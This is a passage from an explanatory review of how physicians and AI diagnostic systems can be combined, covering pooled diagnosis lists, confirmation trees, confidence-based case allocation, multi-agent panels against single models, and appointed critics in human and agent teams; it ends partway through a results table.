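A language model can also revise its own answer after reading physicians' lists of diagnoses, without a scoring rule. Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues tested this in *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025). They gave five models 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital and asked resident physicians from several specialties to list their diagnoses without AI.

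Models that received the physicians' pooled lists included the correct disease more often and ranked it first more often. A single physician's list was less dependable and sometimes made a model's answer worse. The residents also improved when they reconsidered their diagnoses after seeing the list from OpenAI's o1, the best of the five models. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) also reports gains for both humans and AI, in a randomised trial with 1,100 readings by radiologists.

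Lam and colleagues' result supports the idea that physicians know things the models miss, but the study had only 35 cases and no senior specialists took part. The method is also less transparent than a fixed rule. With the rule in the table above, anyone can calculate how much a physician's second choice counted. A language model that has read her list may follow it or ignore it, and its explanation may not show which.

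### Calling a second physician only when needed

Pooling five physicians on every case would be expensive. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper rule, called a hybrid confirmation tree, for choices between two options, such as whether a mole is cancerous. A person and an AI system decide independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

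If each person is right with probability p, the machine is right with probability m, and all errors are independent, then

accuracy of the tree = p × m + p × (1 − m) × p + (1 − p) × m × p

The terms cover three cases: the first person and the machine are both right, only the person is right, or only the machine is right. In the last two, the second person must choose correctly for the tree to be right. With p = 70% and m = 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, more often than the machine alone.

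Berger and colleagues tested the tree by recombining more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer and colonoscopy to fake videos and criminal rearrest. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

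The difference came from what happened after a disagreement. When the machine was right, people who received its advice switched from their own wrong answer only 34% of the time, while the second person in the tree, working independently, sided with the machine in 71% of disagreements. When the machine was wrong, people who received its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the machine's answer only 47% of the time. The tree therefore gained 10.4 points over the advice arrangement when the machine was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong. The gains outweighed the losses because the machine was right 77% of the time. With these differences unchanged, the tree would do better than the advice arrangement wherever the machine was right more than about 53% of the time.

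The second person also has to be competent. The tree did worse in three comparisons with AI that explained its advice, and all three involved fake hotel reviews, which people detected little better than chance. In medicine, this favours having a trainee read first and a senior physician settle disagreements. Disagreements arose in roughly a fifth to a half of cases, depending on the task, so the senior physician would still have many cases to review.

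### Who stands behind a pooled diagnosis

With pooling, no single person has reasoned from the evidence to the diagnosis and can account for it. In the invented example, pulmonary embolism has the highest pooled score, but neither physician thought it the most likely diagnosis. If the patient asks why she needs a scan for a clot, citing the score is a poor answer. The pooled result can also override the judgement of the one physician who has examined her.

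Berger and colleagues answer that a human approves every final choice in their tree. This is true in that the machine's choice can't prevail without a human vote. However, that vote could come from a colleague who has never met the patient, and the two votes together could override the treating physician. Zöller and colleagues suggest a more modest use: giving the pooled list to the physician responsible for the final diagnosis and testing whether she decides better. This restores an accountable person, but she has to know when to accept the list, which is the difficulty pooling was meant to avoid.

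The better defence of pooling is its accuracy. A patient gains little from a physician who can explain her reasoning if a pool would have found the disease she missed. A clinic could require the physician to give a reason or consult a colleague whenever she departs from the pooled diagnosis. The contributors' original lists would remain available to show which of them proposed each diagnosis.

### Separating the machine's cases from the physician's

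Pranav Rajpurkar, a medical AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, think radiologists and AI should do more of their work separately. In a *Radiology* editorial described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they argue that having both work on each scan has produced disappointing results. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says. Besides automation bias, he sees the opposite error, automation neglect, in which radiologists dismiss a correct AI suggestion.

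The editorial proposes three arrangements. In the first, the AI gathers context from the patient's record and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist reads the scan first and the AI drafts the report and recommends follow-up. In the third, called case allocation, the AI handles some scans without a radiologist, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that case allocation was the most promising approach.

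Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to be able to switch between arrangements rather than choose one permanently. A trauma centre might have the AI read chest X-rays first overnight, but have radiologists read them first when they are teaching residents. This would preserve some practice for trainees, who could otherwise lose the chance to learn what a normal scan looks like.

The experimental case for dividing the work comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). In the experiment, professional radiologists received different information about the same kinds of cases. Contextual information, which the AI did not have, improved their performance on average, but AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped.

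The odds from the previous section illustrate the second mistake. Suppose a radiologist's reading alone would multiply the odds of disease by nine, and so would the AI's prediction. If the two were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 81. But if both depend on the same shadow in the X-ray, the AI's prediction adds much less, and a radiologist who counts it in full becomes far too confident. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, the best design gives a case to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human assisted by AI. A version of their paper dated August 2026 keeps the main findings.

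The commentary *Beyond autonomy* argues against autonomous medical AI, but some of its main evidence supports the other side. It cites a 2024 study in which skilled clinicians' accuracy fell by almost half with AI support, because they deferred to the AI even when they had been right. If that is typical, asking the best clinicians to review every AI answer could lead them to make mistakes on cases they would have solved alone.

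### How a threshold divides the cases

The usual way to allocate cases is by the machine's confidence. An AI system that reads chest X-rays might give each one a probability of disease. The machine clears scans that fall below a low threshold set by the hospital, and perhaps reports disease in those above a high one. A radiologist reads the rest.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, the machine gives 600 a probability of disease below 1% and clears them, and gives 50 a probability above 95% and reports disease. It sends the other 350 to radiologists, who now read about a third as many scans as before. Three of the 600 cleared patients have the disease. Radiologists reading those 600 scans might have found two of the three, but also raised 12 false alarms. The hospital has to decide whether two missed patients are worse than 12 unnecessary follow-ups and 600 extra readings. For a disease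 that kills quickly, it should probably lower the 1% threshold, so that the machine clears fewer scans and misses fewer patients.

Confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the scans given a probability of 1% really show disease. Even a calibrated machine should not keep a case merely because it is confident, or pass it on merely because it is unsure. What matters is how it compares with a radiologist on similar cases. If h is the harm of an error and c the cost of a radiologist's reading, the machine should decide when

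h × machine's error rate < h × radiologist's error rate + c

Both error rates come from past cases with a similar score. In practice, a hospital would give missed disease and false alarms different values of h. The formula also shows that an uncertain case may be hard for everyone, and then sending it to a radiologist takes time without making the answer more reliable.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses a similar cost. For each chest X-ray, it considers using the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's probability, and it charges the same amount whenever a radiologist takes part. The data come from 159 radiologists who each read 60 cases, but the analysis uses only readings made without the patient's clinical history. Agarwal and colleagues found that contextual information improved radiologists' performance,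 so a hospital that allocated cases from this analysis could underestimate what its radiologists contribute.

Chest X-rays suit this approach because the question is narrow and a hospital can check thousands of past answers. A full diagnosis is harder to delegate. A hospital can't tell from MAI-DxO's average accuracy which answers it can accept without a physician. It would have to check the system's own probabilities against its patients' later diagnoses before using them to decide.

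### Errors nobody reviews

Delegation removes human review of routine cases. A confidence threshold sends doubtful scans to a radiologist, but no radiologist sees a tumour that the machine classifies as normal tissue with high confidence. The machine can also repeat the error for every similar patient, whereas different radiologists would probably make different mistakes.

Mitchell Katz, who heads New York City's public hospital system, would go further than Rajpurkar and Topol. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him: "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." In the same article, Rishi Seth of the company Rad AI objects that radiologists do more than analyse images, and that replacing them moves the risk to patients. His company has a commercial interest in the debate, but his objection is sound wherever a hospital removes radiologists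 without checking what they used to catch.

Defenders of delegation reply that reviewing routine scans changes few results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it found one. Negative scans are therefore the more natural ones to delegate, but radiologists still disagreed with the AI on 30 in every 1,000 of them, and the study's agreement rate doesn't show how many of those were clots the AI had missed. Even a few missed clots would matter because pulmonary embolism is so dangerous.

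The same study gives some reassurance about relying on AI more heavily. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist handled per month nearly doubled, yet patient mortality did not change. But radiologists still interpreted the scans, so the result is weaker evidence for removing the radiologists.

A hospital could keep part of the old protection by sending a random sample of cleared scans to radiologists without telling them the AI's result. The sample would reveal a growing error rate, though too late for some patients. Rajpurkar and Topol also want pilot programmes that measure what happens to patients, and suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical work. They are waiting for a system that can do the range of work a senior medical resident does, and Rajpurkar says, "We're not there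 yet."

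## Whether several agents diagnose better than one

Most designs for a diagnostic panel assume that several agents diagnose better than one. The analogy with human teams makes this plausible, but the agents on a panel often run on the same model and read the same case file. A panel also makes many more model calls than a single agent. If the panel scores higher, the gain could come from information the single agent lacked, differences between the panel's models, or more computation. A fair test would give the single agent the same computation and tools, but few medical studies do this.

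### What a majority vote can add

Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are right:

exactly three: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309

exactly four: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360

all five: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The sum is 0.837, so the panel is right 83.7% of the time, although no individual agent has become more accurate. Voting helps because the agents seldom make the same mistake.

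Now suppose that in 60% of cases all five agents share one draw, so that they are all right or all wrong. Voting adds nothing in those cases, and the panel is right 70% of the time, like a single agent. In the other 40% the agents are independent:

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.837 = 0.755

Suppose five agents decide by majority vote, and each is right in 70% of cases. If their errors are independent, the vote is right in 83.7% of cases, a gain of 13.7 percentage points over one agent. If all the agents give the same answer in 60% of cases and err independently in the rest, the gain falls to 5.5 points. Adding more agents would not restore the full gain. Even an unlimited number would reach only 82%, because they would still be wrong in 30% of the cases where they all give the same answer.

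Voting can also lower accuracy. If each of five independent agents is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right in 16.3% of cases. The risk is smaller when the agents can name any disease, because their wrong answers may differ from one another, as they did in Zöller and colleagues' pools. The risk remains when a case has one tempting wrong diagnosis that most agents choose.

One model playing five roles may behave much like the panel that shares its draws. Telling the model to answer as a cardiologist changes which findings it emphasises, but adds no training in cardiology. If the model learned little about a rare disease, all five roles have the same gap. They also read the same description of the patient, so a misleading sentence can mislead all of them. Their answers differ only because of the wording of the roles and randomness in how the model generates text. That variation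 may be enough to catch a slip, such as an overlooked laboratory value, but is less likely to supply missing knowledge. The 60% share of common errors is only an illustration, and the real share will differ between models and cases.

### What debate adds to a vote

Most panels discuss a case before they settle on an answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how much this discussion contributes in *Debate or Vote*. In a typical debate between language models, each agent answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and after several rounds the system takes the majority answer. The researchers compared this with a majority vote on the agents' first answers. Across seven general benchmarks, the vote accounted for most of the improvement that other researchers had credited to debate.

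They explain the result with a model in which each agent's belief shifts towards the answers it hears. Suppose an agent's belief carries the weight of ten votes, seven of them for the right answer. It then hears from four other agents, each of which is also right 70% of the time. On average 2.8 of those four support the right answer, so the agent's new belief in it is

(7 + 2.8) / (10 + 4) = 0.70

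In any one case the agent may move towards the truth or away from it, but on average it does neither. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. This kind of debate also makes the agents more alike, so a vote taken afterwards combines fewer independent answers.

The proof assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. That may be too pessimistic for diagnosis, where an agent can point to a fact the others can check, such as a normal antibody level that counts against the leading disease. If good evidence persuades agents more often than bad evidence, their average belief in the right answer will rise. Choi and colleagues found that debate became more useful when they biased the agents' revisions towards correction. Experiments are needed to find out whether medical panels have such a bias without help.

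### Panels built from one model or several

*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of shared errors in diagnosis. Its co-authors include Pranav Rajpurkar, who wants radiologists and AI to work more separately. The researchers adapted the Multi-Agent Conversation framework, in which doctor agents discuss a case under a supervisor. They gave all three doctor agents the same general instructions instead of specialist roles, so the panels differed only in the models behind the doctors.

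Some panels ran all three doctors on one model. The mixed panel ran one doctor each on OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The doctors spoke in turn, each giving a ranked list of diagnoses, until the supervisor judged that the list had settled or the discussion reached 13 turns. The cases were 498 descriptions of rare diseases from the RareBench benchmark and 165 journal case reports from the DiagnosisArena benchmark.

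| | RareBench: ranked first | RareBench: in top ten | DiagnosisArena: ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 31.8% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Gemini alone | 37.6% | 56.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude alone | 29.4% | 55.4% | 19.4% |
| Three o4-mini doctors | 32.7% | 52.3% | 35.8% |
| Three Gemini doctors | 36.6% | 51.9% | 33.9% |
| Three Claude doctors | 33.3% | 57.1% | 32.7% |
| Mixed panel | 39.3% | 61.4% | 36.4% |

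The mixed panel scored highest in every column. Among the same-model panels, three Gemini doctors did worse on the rare diseases than Gemini alone, and three o4-mini doctors did about as well as o4-mini alone. Yuan and colleagues suggest that identical agents can reinforce one another's mistakes or drift away together from a correct first idea, as one would expect from the calculation with shared draws.

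Same-model panels look better in the DiagnosisArena results, but o4-mini supervised all of them, so the Gemini and Claude panels weren't really built from one model. Gemini and Claude each scored about 20% alone and about 33% under o4-mini, which scored 32% by itself, so the supervisor may have supplied much of the gain. The mixed panel scored 36.4% and three o4-mini doctors scored 35.8%, a difference of one case out of 165.

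The researchers tested how the choice of supervisor affected results on the 40 hardest rare-disease cases. When Gemini replaced o4-mini as supervisor, the panel of o4-mini doctors ranked the right disease first in 13 cases instead of six. The mixed panel's results varied less. It got 16 or 17 cases right under each of the three supervisors, two to six more than the best same-model panel. This is decent evidence for mixing models, although 40 cases is a small sample.

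Models from different companies don't always make different errors. On the same 40 cases, of those that the Gemini or Claude panel solved, 75% were solved by both. The o4-mini panel's overlap with each of the others was only about a quarter. A hospital that wanted independent agents would do better to compare their past mistakes than to choose them from different vendors.

Outside that hardest set, the best single model or same-model panel had the right disease in roughly 7% to 14% of cases where the mixed panel missed it. Some of these misses happened because two agents with the wrong answer outweighed the one that was right.

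The comparison between panels is reasonably fair on computation, since the same-model panels made about as many calls as the mixed one, and those running on Gemini or Claude sometimes cost more. The single models used far less computation. The study also didn't test a simple vote among the three different models, without discussion. Zöller and colleagues had already improved diagnosis by pooling different models' lists with a fixed rule, so discussion may contribute little to the mixed panel's advantage.

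### Panels against a better prompt

Comparisons depend as much on the single-model baseline as on the panel. Riccio, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) compared published panels with several ways of prompting a single model in *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning*. They used 862 medical multiple-choice questions from nine sets, each selected because fewer than half of a group of models had answered it correctly. Every method ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

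| Method | Average accuracy over nine sets |
|---|---|
| One model, plain question | 10.8% |
| One model, step-by-step reasoning | 19.1% |
| One model, several reasoned answers and a vote | 19.2% |
| One model, revising its own answer | 19.7% |
| One model, worked examples in the prompt | 21.6% |
| MedAgents, a panel of specialist roles | 13.6% |
| MDAgents, which matches the panel to the question | 14.4% |
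| KAMAC, whose agents can ask for another specialist | 17.6% |

Asking the model to reason step by step beat all three panels, and adding a few worked examples did better still. The panels did beat asking the model the question directly, so a study with only that baseline would have reported a success. Voting over several answers gained almost nothing, which is mathematically expected for questions the model usually gets wrong.

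Some of the panels' deficit comes from MMLU-Pro, where questions can have ten options. MedAgents scored 3% there and MDAgents 9%, while step-by-step reasoning scored 35%. Without that set, the two panels average about 15%, still below step-by-step reasoning at about 17%. Riccio and colleagues warn that the table does not compare methods at equal computation. Panels normally use more than a single step-by-step answer does, so a lack of computation is unlikely to explain their lower scores.

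These results are for a small, older model on questions chosen for their difficulty, so they don't show that panels always lose. *MedAgentBoard* (2025), a benchmark of four kinds of medical task, found that panels did not consistently beat a strong single model on written medical questions. On questions about images and on predictions from patient records, conventional models built for the task generally did better than either panels or single models. Panels helped more with clinical workflow automation, where dividing the work made it more likely that every part of a task got done. That supports using agents to prepare a tumour board more than having them argue about one diagnosis.

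### How unequal the computation is

Researchers often measure a language model's computation by counting tokens, the words or pieces of words it processes. In *TeamMedAgents*, Mishra, Arvan and Zalake (2026) counted tokens for five panels running on a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B. Their panel, which borrows ideas such as leadership and mutual monitoring from research on human teams, used about 2,700 tokens per question. MDAgents used about 20,800. Single agents used between 400 and 1,000 and scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower than their panel.

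On the five question sets that both panels completed, TeamMedAgents averaged 51.9% and MDAgents 40.8%, although MDAgents used more than seven times as many tokens. TeamMedAgents still used roughly three to seven times as many tokens as a single agent. Mishra and colleagues show that a panel can use far fewer tokens than other panels, but a fair comparison would be with the same small model answering each question several times and voting until it had also used 2,700 tokens.

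*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) includes a control of that kind. Its panel changes with the patient. An agent acting as attending physician reads the hospital notes, makes a first judgement and picks three specialists suited to the case. Each specialist votes to keep or refuse every candidate diagnosis, or abstains if the diagnosis falls outside its specialty. If the specialists who vote all agree and outnumber those who abstain, their decision stands. If most abstain, the attending agent's first judgement stands. If the specialists disagree, the attending agent reads their evidence and decides.

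The test used 2,000 hospital records, each with a list of true and false diagnoses to sort. With Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, a single agent got the whole list right in 44.3% of cases and the adaptive panel in 67.1%. But a plain majority vote among agents with identical instructions reached 66.6%, so choosing specialists added half a percentage point. Choosing specialists looks more useful with OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-20B, where the adaptive panel scored 63.2%, a single agent 60.5% and the plain vote 58.6%.

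Lu and colleagues also had a single model answer ten times and took the majority answer, which was barely better than answering once. However, they report setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, to zero for every call. Ten answers at that setting are likely to be nearly identical, so a vote among them would correct little. The comparison therefore understates what one model can do with extra computation. The candidate list also makes the task easier than real diagnosis, where someone first has to think of the disease.

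### Better reports from a longer process

A panel of agents might name the same disease as a single agent but give the physician better reasons and a better plan. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Consilium* on 190 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each of eight versions, one model played up to five clinical roles. It wrote a separate opinion in each role, a moderator merged the opinions into a report, and the roles then accepted the report or objected, for up to five rounds. A last step produced the final opinion.

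A language model scored the results from 0 to 3. The final reports scored higher than the leading role's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. They did best at ranking the patient's problems by importance, where the score rose from 2.31 to 2.83. The score for the clinical conclusion, which includes agreement with the published diagnosis, rose only from 1.27 to 1.38. In an earlier check, the model's scores on that criterion differed from physicians' scores by an average of 1.67 points, so a gain of 0.11 means little. The study is better evidence that the process organises a case well than that it finds the right disease.

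More discussion did not bring higher scores. Reports that every role accepted or settled after one round averaged 2.53, while those that needed three or more averaged 2.44. The later rounds may still have helped, since the number of rounds varied greatly between models and the study didn't compare the same reports with and without them. But Bokov and colleagues reasonably suggest testing an early stop, given that a complete case used between 107,000 and 133,000 tokens on average.

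The leading role's opinion is also a weak baseline because the model wrote it from one specialist's point of view, while the final step could draw on up to five such opinions and all the reviews. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the same model writing a full report alone, then criticising and revising it, with the same number of tokens as the team used. They also cite compute-matched work outside medicine, where debate may have a much smaller advantage over repeated answers from one model than over a single answer.

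### Evidence found during the discussion

The case for a panel is stronger when it brings in facts that the model did not have. Riccio and colleagues tested searching the medical literature at different points in their system's process. Searching before any reasoning, using only the question, raised accuracy from 23.4% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 26.3% when the agent answered first, a challenger then pointed out a gap in its reasoning, and a separate component searched the literature for information on that gap.

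One question shows why it matters when the system searches. A man loses feeling along the outer side of his forearm after heavy lifting, and the model must say which movement will be weak. The early search returned accurate facts about the radial nerve, which encouraged the wrong answer, weak extension of the wrist. The later search came after the challenger had questioned the radial nerve. The system then looked up the musculocutaneous nerve, which serves that strip of skin, and correctly chose weak bending of the elbow.

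The researchers tried the targeted search with a single generalist agent and with a panel that began with two specialists. Both scored 26.3% on the same questions. Without the search, the panel scored 20.3% with the challenger and 18.1% without it, so the search helped the panel considerably. The two arrangements differed in more than the number of agents, and the generalist also had several helpers that checked its work and retrieved evidence. Still, the results hint that information mattered more than a second specialist.

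Adding more specialists gave mixed results. Recruiting them after a challenge raised accuracy from 20.3% to 21.1% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 46% to 54% with the stronger GPT-4.1-mini on 100 questions. But when the researchers combined recruitment with the targeted search, accuracy fell from 26.3% to 23.0% with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.0% to 33.9% with GPT-4.1-mini. They suspect that the new specialists repeated what the others had already learned from the retrieved evidence, so the vote counted the same evidence several times.

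The targeted versions made about three to five extra model calls per question in each turn, and the study has no control with the same number of calls. The extra computation could therefore explain part of the improvement, but it can't easily explain all of it, since the early search and the combined system also used extra calls and did worse.

### Equal budgets outside medicine

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) comes closer to a fair comparison. It compared one agent with four ways of organising several, giving all of them standard tools and token budgets, and tested 180 configurations on financial analysis, web research, planning and office tasks.

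The result depended on the task. A central coordinator improved performance by about 81% on financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts at the same time. On planning tasks, where each step depended on the one before, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Extra agents also helped less, or did harm, once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Errors multiplied more when agents worked separately, with nobody checking their results, than when they worked under a coordinator.

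In diagnosis, separate agents can read a scan, a tissue sample and ten years of notes, as in the financial task, but the choice of the next test depends on the last result, as in the planning task. If the findings carry over to medicine, a panel should help more with preparing a large record than with running the work-up. Strong models may also be past the point where extra agents help, since several now solve well over 45% of difficult published cases alone. No medical study has yet confirmed this pattern under equal budgets.

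### One model with a strict protocol

One model could be instructed to do much of what a panel is supposed to do, such as listing alternatives and looking for contrary evidence. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, objecting that panels control which agents speak but not how each one reasons, and that every extra role adds to the cost.

Their protocol has one model fill in a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each piece of evidence. In each cell, the model records whether the evidence supports the candidate, opposes it or is irrelevant. For opposing evidence, it also records which finding is responsible. A candidate survives if it has more support than opposition and the most important evidence supports it. If fewer than half the candidates are eliminated, the model must examine the evidence again. Otherwise, it gives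 the survivor with the most support, on a single line in a fixed format.

A physician could check such a table more quickly than a long debate. But the counting is crude because each supporting finding adds one point, so two vague symptoms can outweigh a good test unless the protocol treats the test as key evidence. The weight of evidence that Le and colleagues used would give the test more influence. Shared errors also remain a problem. Liu and colleagues prove that more evidence makes the right conclusion more likely, but their proof assumes that the errors in different cells are independent, and one model fills in all the cells.

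The protocol's effect depended on the model in a test on 200 cases from traditional Chinese medicine, in which the model chose the underlying causes and the syndrome from ten options. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, entirely because the protocol made it finish answers it otherwise left incomplete. Kimi K3's syndrome scores became much more consistent, with their standard deviation between runs falling from 0.218 to 0.007. Two Qwen3 models that already gave orderly answers lost between 0.09 and 0.12.

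Liu and colleagues conclude that structure helps models that fail to finish or format their answers and makes models that don't somewhat worse. So if a panel beats a single model, the reason may be that its procedure made the models complete their work, which a checklist could also do. But the study did not include a panel, and it gave the models the candidate diagnoses, so it didn't test whether a single model would think of the right disease. It also measured agreement with experts in traditional Chinese medicine, whose syndromes are not the diseases in a hospital's differential diagnosis.

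### What explains MAI-DxO's advantage

MAI-DxO produced one larger gain, raising GPT-5.5's accuracy on the journal cases by almost 15 percentage points. But it added only about four points to GPT-5 on those cases, and it made almost no difference to either model on the emergency cases.

The comparisons did not give the single model and the panels equal computation. The single model worked from a short, plain prompt, while the panel deliberated at every step, and the 2025 ensemble ran several whole panels on each case. The reported savings are on medical tests and do not show that the panel used less computation.

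The panel and the single agent also had different instructions. On the journal cases, GPT-5.5 alone scored lower than the older GPT-5, though it probably knew no less medicine. Under the plain prompt, it may have stopped too early or asked too few questions, which the panel's rules would have corrected. A single agent with a similar list of duties might have gained as much. In the 2025 version, one model played all five roles, so the panel already differed little from a single agent with a detailed prompt.

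Finally, the panel and the single model diagnosed from different facts, because each chose its own questions and tests. In the hand sanitizer case, only the panel asked about poisoning. Asking the right question is a diagnostic skill, and the benchmark rightly rewards it. But we can't tell from the final score whether the panel would reason better than the single model if both had the same findings.

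### A comparison that would separate the causes

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Every system would work on cases published after its models finished training, and all would get the same token budget except in the first comparison.

| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| One answer, or many answers from the same model with a vote | More computation |
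| A vote within one model, or a vote among different models | Different models |
| A vote, or a discussion among the same models | The discussion |
| One agent with a full list of duties, or the same model in several roles | Dividing the roles |
| The same system with or without a literature search | Outside information |

For a panel that orders tests, the researchers could also give the single model every answer and test result the panel obtained, without the panel's reasoning, and ask for a diagnosis. If the single model then matched the panel, the panel's advantage would lie in choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. If the single model still did worse, the panel would be reasoning better from the same facts. The researchers could also test this explanation in reverse by giving the panel the findings that the single model collected.

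The experiment would need more cases than most of these studies used. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75.5%, the gain in the calculation with shared errors, requires roughly 1,000 cases per system if each system is tested on different patients. Testing every system on the same patients would reduce that number, but 40 rare-disease cases would still be far too few.

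## Whether the agents and the physician correct or merely echo each other

A panel's discussion corrects a wrong diagnosis only if someone objects to it and the others accept the better argument. Designers usually try to ensure that someone objects by appointing a challenger. Committees appointed critics long before that, and researchers were measuring the critics' effect on people decades before anyone gave a language model the role.

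### Appointed critics in human groups

In devil's advocacy, one member is assigned to attack the group's preferred plan. In dialectical inquiry, the group also hears a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, reports that past research found groups performed better with either technique than with uncontested expert advice. A 1990 meta-analysis by Schwenk, which statistically combined the results of earlier experiments, had already favoured devil's advocacy over such advice.

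Unopposed advice is a fair baseline for a physician who would otherwise receive one recommendation from a machine. But that comparison doesn't show whether an appointed critic is as useful as a colleague who really disagrees. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared the two and found the appointed critic less effective.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) includes her description of an experiment. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read opinions attributed to other people but written by the experimenters. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. A third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high sum. B's arguments for a high sum were the same whether participants believed that B meant them or learned that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. Afterwards, the participants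 listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mainly led them to find more support for the view they already held, and did little to make them think in new directions.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of the solutions that people proposed. Some participants knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the position she had to defend, some knew that she didn't, and some didn't know her view. The sincere dissenter was more useful than all of the devil's advocates, including the one whose real opinion matched her role, so it apparently isn't enough for the critic to believe her own arguments.

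Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a person who truly disagrees stimulates our own thinking, whereas we can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. She also says a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so a single challenge frees others to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong.

Sincere disagreement doesn't always help either, since a group may argue at length without hearing the fact that would settle the question. In a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, each group had some facts that only one member knew. Groups whose members began with conflicting preferences did no better than the rest.

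Every challenger agent is playing a role, because it has been instructed to object. A physician who knows this may discount its objections, as Nemeth's participants seem to have done. Other agents might not discount them, because they only read text and a designer can hide which agent is the challenger. Nobody appears to have repeated Nemeth's comparison using a panel of agents, although it would be easy.

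### Software that criticised laboratory diagnoses

Unlike a devil's advocate, the software critics of the 1980s and 1990s objected only when they found a problem. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a review for Canada's defence research agency, explains that a critiquing system, such as ATTENDING, assesses the user's own solution. Some critics work out their own solution and compare the two, while others check the user's solution directly for flaws.

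Irandoust gives two reasons to prefer a program that criticizes the user's solution over an expert system, which returns its own. An expert system needs to know enough to solve the whole problem, but a critic can be useful with partial knowledge. The user of an expert system must also accept or reject a solution she had no part in making and may not fully understand. Criticism from a program may be easier to take than criticism from a colleague because it stays private. People can still find it intrusive, particularly if it interrupts their work.

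*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) tested such a critic on a real laboratory task. Before some blood transfusions, a medical technologist has to work out which antibodies in the patient's blood could attack the donor's red cells, using a grid of test reactions to rule antibodies out one by one. A mistake can lead to a dangerous transfusion. AIDA pointed out apparent errors while the technologist worked.

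Technologists who solved four cases with AIDA's criticism misidentified significantly fewer antibodies than a group who solved them with no support (p < 0.000005). One case was deliberately difficult for AIDA too, because its knowledge did not fully cover it. The technologists who used AIDA still tended to do better on that case, though Guerlain and colleagues describe this only as a trend. They contrast it with the usual problem with automated advice, which is that people fail to recover from the machine's faulty reasoning. AIDA's users had a basis for judging the criticism because they had done the task themselves.

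This is the best evidence that a machine's objections can correct human errors in diagnosis, but the task was a favourable one. It has explicit rules, so AIDA could often tell when a technologist had broken one. A challenger that disputes a diagnosis of heart failure has no comparable rules to check against. The experiment also compared criticism with no help, so it can't show that criticism works better than a plain recommendation.

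### Challenger agents

Ke and colleagues' *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (2024), an early medical test with language models, used 16 cases in which cognitive bias had led doctors to a wrong diagnosis. Fifteen came from published reports. The other came from a physician's own practice, so the model could not have read about it online. The agents received only the information available up to the doctors' first diagnosis.

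OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo played all the agents. The smallest team had a junior resident who made the diagnosis, a second resident who acted as devil's advocate, and a recorder who summarised the discussion. A second team added a specialist, and a third instead added a senior doctor, who looked for cognitive biases in the first diagnosis and kept the residents from settling on an answer too soon. Each team discussed every case five times, and three human doctors diagnosed the same cases without discussion.

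| | First diagnosis correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Residents and recorder | 0 of 80 | 51 of 80 (64%) |
| With a specialist | 0 of 80 | 55 of 80 (69%) |
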